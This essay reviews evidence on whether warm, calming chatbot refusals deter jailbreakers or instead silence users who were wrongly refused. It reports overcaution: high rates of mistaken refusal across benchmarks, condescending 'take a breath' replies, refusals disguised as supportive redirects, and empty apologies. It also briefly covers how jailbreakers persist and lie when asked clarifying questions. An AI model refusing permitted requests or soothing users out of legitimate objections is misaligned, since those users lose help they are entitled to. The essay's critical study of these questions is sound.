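A plain statement of consequences did at least as well as an appeal to feeling or an offer of help. In 2021, the warnings about police and the law did better than both warnings about harm, including the one about other people's distress, which is the closest these trials come to expressed unease. In 2024, 12 percentage points fewer people entered after the deterrent message with an image than after the therapeutic one with an image. The samples are too small to be sure that consequences work better, but nothing in the three trials suggests that a softer message does. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 0 to 24 points, and the 14-point gap between the best and worst warnings of 2021 could also be due to chance.

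Part of the effect may come from the interruption itself. People who saw a warning could turn back at the warning or at the landing page, while the control group could do so only at the landing page. No group saw a blank page with a button to click, so nobody knows how many people would have turned back there.

In the 2022 figures, 79% of the people who clicked past a warning and reached the landing page then clicked "enter", compared with 64% of those who reached it without a warning. The warnings most likely turned away people who were only curious and left the determined ones. If refusals work similarly, a well-chosen sentence could reduce the number of people who try again but barely affect those most likely to succeed.

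A chatbot company would also find the most effective warnings hard to copy. It can't honestly threaten someone with arrest for requesting an explicit story about adults, although it can say that it closes accounts. In Prichard's trials, the sites never refused anyone before they clicked "enter", and the researchers could not see whether people who turned back went to another pornography site soon afterwards.

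The people these warnings are ultimately meant for may also be unusually open to persuasion. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports a survey on the anonymous network Tor in which 48.1% of people who used sexual images of children wanted to stop. A therapeutic message gives those people a way to act on that wish. Few of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed seem to have wanted to stop, since most were enjoying themselves.

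### A warning and a chatbot on Pornhub

From February 2021, people in Britain who searched the pornography site Pornhub for terms associated with child abuse saw a similar warning that such material is illegal, with details of a confidential helpline. In March 2022, a chatbot with scripted replies began to appear alongside the warning. About 80% of its users clicked buttons instead of typing.

*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) followed the project until August 2023. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, leading to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or chats. That is roughly one call or chat for every 41,000 appearances. The evaluators read a sample of the typed conversations and found some of them disappointing. Even one call may matter a great deal if it prevents abuse, but very few people accepted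 an invitation to talk about their behavior.

Searches for abuse material fell significantly over the period. The evaluators count this as a deterrent effect, but they had no data from before the warning and no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. The warning and the chatbot also appeared together for most of the project. The site switched off the chatbot for four weeks in 2023, but it had changed the warning's wording shortly before, and the evaluators could not separate the effects.

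The child-protection charity NWG Network reports that a single warning stopped people in 82% of sessions. That figure assumes that everyone who made only one such search would otherwise have made another. This is doubtful because, in Kireyev's chat logs for several models, about 70% of people sent no second message even when the model had answered the first.

### Empathy for someone else

In a field experiment published in 2021, Dominik Hangartner and colleagues divided 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages into a control group, which got no reply, and groups that got replies encouraging empathy, using humor or warning of consequences. Over the next four weeks, users who got the empathy replies posted fewer xenophobic messages than the control group (by 0.1 standard deviations) and deleted more of their old ones (by 0.2). Humor had no consistent effect, and neither did warnings,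 which had worked on GetFit.

*Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the Immigration Policy Lab's summary of its own research, reports about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic comments. A drop of that size can equal only 0.1 standard deviations if a few people post a great many of these comments. For example, if the control group averaged 1.5 such comments with a standard deviation of 5, a one-third drop would be 0.5 comments, or 0.1 standard deviations.

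This looks like the best evidence so far that a kind reply changes behavior, but the replies encouraged empathy with the targets of the hate speech, as Gemperli explains in a report for the University of Zurich. They offered its author no sympathy, so they were not warm in the way a warm refusal is. A chatbot's equivalent would be a refusal that describes who could get hurt. That might work for a request to write a humiliating message to a classmate, but it applies less to a request for an explicit story about invented adults.

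The warnings on Twitter may have failed because a stranger's warning is easy to dismiss. Prichard's warnings filled the screen at the moment of decision, and some cited an official body. If believability explains the difference, a chatbot's warning would work only if the company were known to act on it.

### Reflective questions and willing clients

Counselors who use motivational interviewing ask open questions such as "What would be different if you drank less?" They then repeat back what the client says, especially anything in favor of changing. Clients supply their own reasons for changing, so they feel little pressure to resist. Meta-analyses have generally found modest average benefits, mostly for drinking and other health habits.

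A counseling client has usually agreed to the conversation and often has mixed feelings about the habit. A person who has asked a chatbot for a working virus wants the virus and has just been refused. "What do you hope to gain from this?" may then sound like an accusation, as "Why did you say that?" perhaps did to people who had insulted a voice chatbot. It may also seem to invite the user to offer a better pretext. A counselor can spend half an hour building on the client's answers, whereas a refusal contains only one question, which the user can ignore.

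A little evidence comes from ordinary persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked human persuaders how they had tried to change people's minds about political issues. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied less on facts than on storytelling, appeals to the other person's values, or asking open questions and reflecting back the answers. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This does not test reflective questions on their own, because the persuaders chose their methods and the category also includes storytelling and appeals to values. The researchers also cite a large study in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

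### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a program. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ordinary people shifted participants' agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and champion debaters shifted it by 8.3. AI shifted it by 13.9 in the two experiments that included debaters.

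The advantage came from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the length and speed of a human debater, they made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Across all the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The limits also made people feel less understood, but lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments nearly twice as much.

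Models use very little of this ability when they refuse. Half of the refusals that Kireyev examined from one GPT-4 version were under about 60 words, and a sentence of sympathy contains no claims. A model could instead argue at length that the user should drop the request, but longer refusals may keep people in the conversation, and a detailed case against making a virus might reveal something about how to make one. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a company that trained its model only to deter people might teach it to invent dangers.

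In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than those who had chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 7 pence. The AI had been told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, so this result also suggests that facts persuade people.

### One point and 21 points

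People in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a general-purpose chatbot that people used for their own purposes. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in one group covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

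The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point. Some of the difference is due to timing, since the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended.

One reason was that the subject seldom came up, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it. A calming reply avoids this problem because it appears whenever the model refuses. But rarity explains only a small part of the gap. Even among people whom the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments came as brief remarks, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212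 in the open one. A sympathetic sentence in a refusal is closer to these brief remarks than to the open conversation.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. If calming replies had the same effect on jailbreakers, some would move to another company's model.

Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. So the 21 points are best read as the effect a chatbot can have on someone who has agreed to listen.

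### Changing a mind and stopping an attempt

Jailbreakers may be harder to persuade than people with firm political views. Among participants in the British experiments who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, so AI can do more than nudge the undecided. But these participants gave up nothing by changing a survey answer, and the donors gave up only part of a £1 bonus. A jailbreaker who stops loses something they wanted, perhaps after an afternoon's work.

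We also can't tell much from an average shift about the people who most want a forbidden output. Suppose we rate how much people want it from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 tries again. A reply that lowered every rating by 14 points, about as much as AI moved political opinions, would stop everyone between 50 and 64. A person at 90 would drop to 76 and try again. Most of the remaining attempts would still come from determined people, as seems to have happened with attempts to enter Prichard's fake site.

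The reply's effect would also have to last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation decision. Unlike someone who answers a poll or donates once, a jailbreaker who has been dissuaded can try again the next evening and needs only one success.

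Finally, a chatbot whose position seems fixed is likely to discourage ordinary users, including those it has wrongly refused, more than jailbreakers. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and were more persuaded, because they assumed its position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. Jailbreakers assume they can change a chatbot's position, since they would not otherwise try.

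## Effects on people with a legitimate objection

A calming reply can do the most harm when it silences someone who is right, such as a bookshop customer who only wants to know whether a novel will upset her widowed friend.

### How a kind reply could silence her

The chatbot could respond to the user's feelings and ignore her point: "It's thoughtful of you to worry about her, and I'm sorry this is frustrating." To show that such replies silence people, researchers would have to find that fewer people object to a mistaken refusal after reading one, and that those who stop objecting still think the refusal was a mistake, because otherwise the reply has persuaded them.

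Changing the subject is harder to judge. "Shall I suggest a gentle novel for someone who is grieving?" might lead her to a better present, in which case she has lost nothing. A researcher could look for evidence of harm by contacting people the day after they went along with the new topic and asking whether they still need the original answer or have had to find it elsewhere.

A chatbot that says it is uncomfortable could make users feel unkind for insisting. If it says "Being asked again makes me uncomfortable," a user trying to help a friend has to either give up or appear to bully someone. If users do react this way, they can be expected to report guilt, apologize to the chatbot or weaken their requests, and considerate users can be expected to drop their objections more often than others.

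The chatbot could also treat her disagreement as distress by saying, "I can hear that you're upset. Let's take a breath." She may be perfectly calm, but the conversation is now about her state of mind, and an irritated answer will seem to confirm that she is upset. Researchers could look for calm objections that receive such replies, and for users who use their next message to deny being upset. Li and colleagues think that an extreme version, sympathy that implies the user is ill, may provoke people to contest a refusal.

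### Twenty attackers and eighty others

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mix of users matters. Suppose 1,000 people would persist after a flat refusal, of whom 200 are attempting a jailbreak and 800 have been wrongly refused. If a calming reply cuts persistence by 10 percentage points in both groups, it stops 20 attackers and silences 80 people with a fair objection. A company that counted only the total would see persistence fall by a tenth and might consider the reply a success.

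Let *a* be the attackers' share of the people who would persist, *d* the cut in persistence among attackers, and *c* the cut among everyone else. The number of people silenced for each attacker stopped is

[(1 − *a*) / *a*] × (*c* / *d*)

The part in square brackets depends on who uses the chatbot. The ratio *c* / *d* is smaller for a more selective reply.

| Attackers per 1,000 | Cut among attackers | Cut among others | Attackers stopped | Others silenced | Silenced per attacker stopped |
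|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 points | 10 points | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| 200 | 20 points | 5 points | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 200 | 5 points | 15 points | 10 | 120 | 12 |
| 500 | 10 points | 10 points | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 points | 10 points | 2 | 98 | 49 |

If one in five people who receive a calming reply is an attacker, the reply must be four times as likely to stop an attacker as to silence someone with a legitimate objection, just to stop as many people as it wrongly silences. If one in 50 is an attacker, it must be 49 times as likely.

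Nobody knows the real mix of attackers and people with legitimate objections. In Kireyev's logs, 19.5% of the messages that followed a refusal were escalations, which is close to the hypothetical fifth. But many attackers probably belong in his much larger category of people who tried again. Shao and colleagues found adversarial intent in only 0.6% of Claude.ai conversations with friction, although most of that friction did not involve refusals.

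There is slightly more evidence about selectivity, and it is discouraging. Prichard's warnings seem to have turned away curious visitors more than determined ones, and Tomaino found that people argue less when they assume an AI's position is fixed, which jailbreakers don't assume. Both findings point toward the third row of the table, where the reply is better at stopping legitimate objections than jailbreak attempts.

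Counting people also treats every stopped attacker as a harm prevented, when some of them would have failed anyway. If each attacker has a 33% chance of eventually succeeding, as with 20 attempts at 2% each, stopping 20 of them prevents about seven successes. If half of the 80 silenced people would have got their answer by insisting, the reply leaves 40 people without an answer. A company could reasonably withhold 40 answers about novels to prevent seven working computer viruses, but it would be much harder to justify withholding 40 answers about medication to prevent seven explicit stories.

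The company could also wrongly refuse fewer people. If it halved its mistaken refusals, 400 people would get an answer without having to insist, and the same calming reply would silence 40 people instead of 80.

### How often models refuse by mistake

Rates of mistaken refusal vary widely between models and subjects. Current models refuse few of the harmless but dangerous-looking requests in the older public test sets. But when Jordan tested six models in August 2026, they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set.

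The spread is even wider in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models on the same research prompts and found overall refusal rates from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not reflect the level of risk.

People who build such tests choose requests that models are likely to misjudge, so most users will see far fewer mistakes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 very rarely refuses harmless prompts related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Programmers may see more mistaken refusals. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

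Some blocks come from a separate filter, so neither a kinder message nor any other conversation with the model can lift them. In Jordan's tests, about half of one model's refusals came from a filter. Anthropic expects the filters on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses as a precaution, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it, so that it blocks many fewer harmless biology requests.

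### Agreeing with the user and still refusing

These tests count a refusal as mistaken when the request is safe. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied a different kind of legitimate objection, from people who want help getting around a rule that doesn't deserve obedience. They generated 1,290 cases, such as a journalist trying to work under authoritarian censorship. Some were controls in which the rule was fair. In the rest, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or should have allowed an exception. They discarded any of these in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

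The researchers tested 18 model configurations, which declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a bad rule. Some of those requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system, but the models also declined 59.6% of the others. These figures include what the researchers call deflection, in which the model offers sympathy, general information or another route but the user still can't do what they wanted help with.

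In 56.5% of these refusals, the model considered whether the rule deserved obedience. A user may therefore read a thoughtful discussion of why a rule is unfair and still get no help. This could end an argument more effectively than a flat refusal, because the user has no disagreement left to press. The study did not test this, since each request was a single message with no follow-up. The 56.5% figure is probably too high, because the automated judge flagged such reasoning more often than human reviewers did.

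Some of these refusals may have been justified. A user in a dispute with a landlord gives the model only one side, and a company may decide that its model shouldn't help people break rules on that basis. Greater willingness to help doesn't solve the problem. Grok 4 helped people evade rules in 58.0% of the cases where the rule was bad, the highest rate of any model, but also in 33.5% of the cases where the rule was fair.

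### Told to take a breath

In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had been soothing people who didn't need it. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the previous version sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and it could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. The company said the new version would refuse fewer questions without good reason and use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

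Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* describes complaints on Reddit from people who felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. Some canceled their subscriptions. These complaints are good evidence that chatbots treat ordinary questions as distress and that some people resent it. But they are a poor measure of how often such language silences people, because those who accepted the advice to breathe and dropped a fair question had little reason to post about it.

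Many models name a user's feelings while keeping their position. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models the same scripted conversations, in which a user pressed harder over four messages. In one script the user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54, and in another they wanted a doctor's note for a sick day they had not taken. Across the first three scripts, Anthropic's models kept their position and named the user's feeling in 77% of conversations, compared with an average of 41% for all models and 28% for OpenAI's. Each company's newest models did this more often than its older ones.

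In Parikh's scripted conversations, the models were right to hold firm because the user was wrong or wanted something the model shouldn't provide. But a sentence such as "I understand this is frustrating" would fit just as easily into a reply to a user who was right. None of the scripts include such a user, so they show that models give calming replies but not how those replies affect people with a legitimate objection.

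An apology can be equally empty. Parikh cites a 2026 study by Alnasser and colleagues, who challenged 14 models once in each of 2,310 scenarios. In most cases where the models apologized, they stood by their original claim. A user who reads "I'm sorry" may reasonably expect a correction, and has to read carefully to notice that there isn't one.

### A refusal that people don't notice

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Only 13 of the surveyed users had ever encountered a refusal, so the study provides useful examples but can't show how common they are.

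Several interviewees described refusals in which the chatbot had misunderstood them. One man said that a single drink now made him more tired than it used to. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He found this infantilizing because he already knew that doctors existed, and he began to wonder what the system might do with his information. The chatbot told a woman who was thinking about uses of a prayer that it could not break curses for her.

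One user's account supports the worry about soft refusals. Flat refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she came to prefer them because she could tell when she had triggered one. Soft refusals kept a supportive tone while steering the conversation elsewhere. She called this "camouflage" and said it made what was going on harder to work out. People can't object to a refusal they haven't noticed, but they may learn to notice. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* found that students needed only a few encounters to predict when the model would refuse and roughly what it would write.

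The interviews also show that users who stop objecting don't always feel helped. The man who decided that the chatbot was just trying to be safe added, "But I still felt like nobody could help me." Another man who stopped objecting said that when the chatbot told him he was getting too worked up, he realized it had a reason and started to feel better.

Professionals rated the psychological effects of example refusals slightly more favorably than users did, with an average of 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Tang and colleagues drew the examples from news stories and Reddit posts, which favor bad experiences. Still, the difference is a reason not to let clinicians alone decide whether a calming reply has helped.

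### Politeness toward a needy machine

The best experimental evidence on whether a machine's emotional appeals change what people do comes from companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps replied when a user said goodbye. For five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional appeal or other pressure to get the user to stay, while the sixth, a wellness app, never used any.

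In a later experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received a randomly assigned reply. People who got an ordinary goodbye sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who got "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" sent 0.93. A teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," had the largest effect, with an average of 3.60.

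Guilt did not explain any of these increases. The teaser drew extra messages by making people curious, and the more demanding appeals did so partly by making people angry. Among those who kept writing after the "I need you" reply, 20.8% pushed back. These results are evidence against the idea that a machine can easily shame people into silence, although guilt might be stronger after months with the same companion than after 15 minutes.

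But politeness clearly affected what people wrote. After the same plea, 54.2% of those who continued answered courteously, and some reassured the bot while repeating that they had to go. A user whose request was wrongly refused might likewise comfort a chatbot that expressed unease, and ask for less the next time. A trial should therefore check the content of each reply, so that it counts "You've misread my question" as pushback but not "Sorry, I didn't mean to upset you, never mind."

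Appeals can also drive people away permanently. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed people one of these exchanges and asked how likely they were to stop using the app. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after the "I need you" reply and 46 after a neutral one. If a refusal that expresses unease has a similar effect, some people with a fair objection will leave without raising it.

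### Listening that changes nothing

Research on customers and employees is more relevant, because many of the people studied had a real grievance. In a field experiment published in 2010, the economist Johannes Abeler and colleagues worked with a large eBay seller whose customers had left neutral or negative ratings. The seller asked these customers to withdraw their ratings, and either apologized or offered them a few euros. Of the customers who received an apology, 45% withdrew their rating, compared with 23% of those offered money.

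The apology cost the seller nothing and didn't fix the customers' problems, yet it led to the removal of nearly half of their complaints from public view. This is the closest thing to a test of how warmth affects people with a legitimate objection. However, the customers may have sincerely forgiven the seller, and some may have seen the offer of money as a bribe. The comparison also doesn't show how many would have removed their complaints if the seller had simply asked.

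People value being heard even when it can't affect the result. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, the experimenter set a goal for students to work toward. Some students could comment before the decision, some only after it, and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards rated the procedure as fairer than those who had no say did, though less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. People might likewise see a refusal as fairer if the chatbot responds warmly to their objection before repeating it.

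The benefit may not last. In a 2012 paper, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied what they called pseudo voice, in which managers invite opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict. A user who has explained herself five times to a sympathetic chatbot without effect may similarly stop explaining. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may read an occasional refusal as caution but repeated ones as incompetence, which would give her another reason to give up.

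The sociologist Erving Goffman described a more deliberate version in 1952. After confidence tricksters take a victim's money, one may stay behind to console him so that he accepts the loss and doesn't go to the police. They call this cooling the mark out. Goffman argued that ordinary institutions do something similar for people whose hopes they disappoint, for instance by offering someone a lesser position than the one they wanted. A redirect that doesn't meet the user's need works the same way.

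The comparison fits wrongly refused users much better than jailbreakers, because the victim of a con has a genuine complaint and the person consoling him profits from his silence. A chatbot company usually hasn't cheated anyone, and its designers may add sympathy because they think people deserve it. But whatever they intend, if the company measures success by how few people object, it will reward replies that calm people into dropping their objections.

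The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues in a 2018 article that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits a real wrong, even if it makes things worse for the person who feels it. Telling people to calm down because anger won't help them ignores whether they have something to be angry about. She also argues that victims suffer a further injustice when they have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting their own interests.

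Srinivasan is concerned with serious matters such as racism, while a chatbot's refusal to discuss a novel is usually just annoying. The argument has more force when someone can't get information about their own medication, or when a model repeatedly treats questions about their religion as dangerous. The chatbot can still express sympathy in these cases, but the argument implies that it should first check whether the complaint is correct, and that a user's anger isn't evidence that the complaint is wrong.

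### Questions that can change the answer

Kindness could also help people object. Someone who feels respected may explain what they meant rather than swear or leave, as they might if they felt accused. The man who had mentioned his drinking told Tang's team that a gentle check would have kept him from feeling unsafe, and he suggested wording like "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" The woman with the prayer wanted the chatbot to ask what people mean before it refuses.

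Explaining helps, at least with simulated users. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) started from 398 requests that sounded harmful but had an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity online for a marketing course. A program played the user, following a script of moves, and 14 models replied. The study then measured how much of the harmless information the user needed appeared in the replies.

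GPT-5.4 gave 31.4% of it in the first reply. It gave 65.4% over a conversation in which the user clarified the innocent purpose, and 42.8% over one in which the user only protested, rephrased or hesitated. Across the models, replies to an explanation of purpose scored 16.4 points above the model's average, while replies to bare protest scored 7.1 points below it. Replies to "I see, okay" scored 16.1 points below average, partly because that message asks for nothing, but it is also what a user might write after being successfully calmed.

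If a warm reply leads people to explain themselves instead of protesting, more of them should get the right answer. Nobody appears to have tested this. Inviting people to explain, without expressing sympathy, might have the same effect.

The effect on the user depends largely on what the invitation asks. A clarifying question can change the chatbot's answer, whereas a reflective question is meant to change how the user thinks or feels. "Do you want to know how it ends, or only whether it deals with suicide?" is a clarifying question, because the chatbot can answer the customer if she chooses the second option. No reply to a reflective question such as "What would you gain by knowing now?" would get her the information.

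The wording doesn't always show the difference. In an example that OpenAI published, a user asked GPT-5.2 Instant for help with trajectories in long-distance archery. The reply had a long preamble about what the model couldn't do, and then a question about whether this was for a game, a story or physics, or for real archery. This looked like a clarifying question, but the reply went on, "Either way, I can proceed with a safe version," so the level of help was already set before the user answered.

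Developers can easily test whether the user's answer to a model's question affects what the model does next. They can take a conversation that ends with the question, send several different answers, and compare the replies. If an innocent explanation, a suspicious one and "none of your business" all lead to the same refusal, the question has no use except to occupy or calm the user.

Attackers can lie when they answer clarifying questions. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested became less safe as conversations went on. With Qwen3-Next-80B, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose from 9.4% after the first message to 65.0% by the end of conversations with clarifications. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose only from 7.9% to 12.2%. On a five-point scale of harm, the Qwen model's score rose by 2.4 points when the user gave an explanation and by 1.8 points when the user didn't,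 so much of the increase came from continuing the conversation.

A model can limit what a liar gains by its choice of question. If it asks "Are you a nurse?", anyone can say yes, and a model that believes the answer may release everything. If it asks whether the person needs to know the safe dose or the lethal dose, an attacker who lies and chooses the safe dose learns only that. This kind of question won't help people who have a legitimate need to know the lethal dose, such as a doctor treating an overdose.

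Asking the customer a question is also pointless when a separate filter has made the decision, because she could explain her friend's situation perfectly and still be refused. The considerate reply is then to tell her that rewording won't help and where she can report the mistake.
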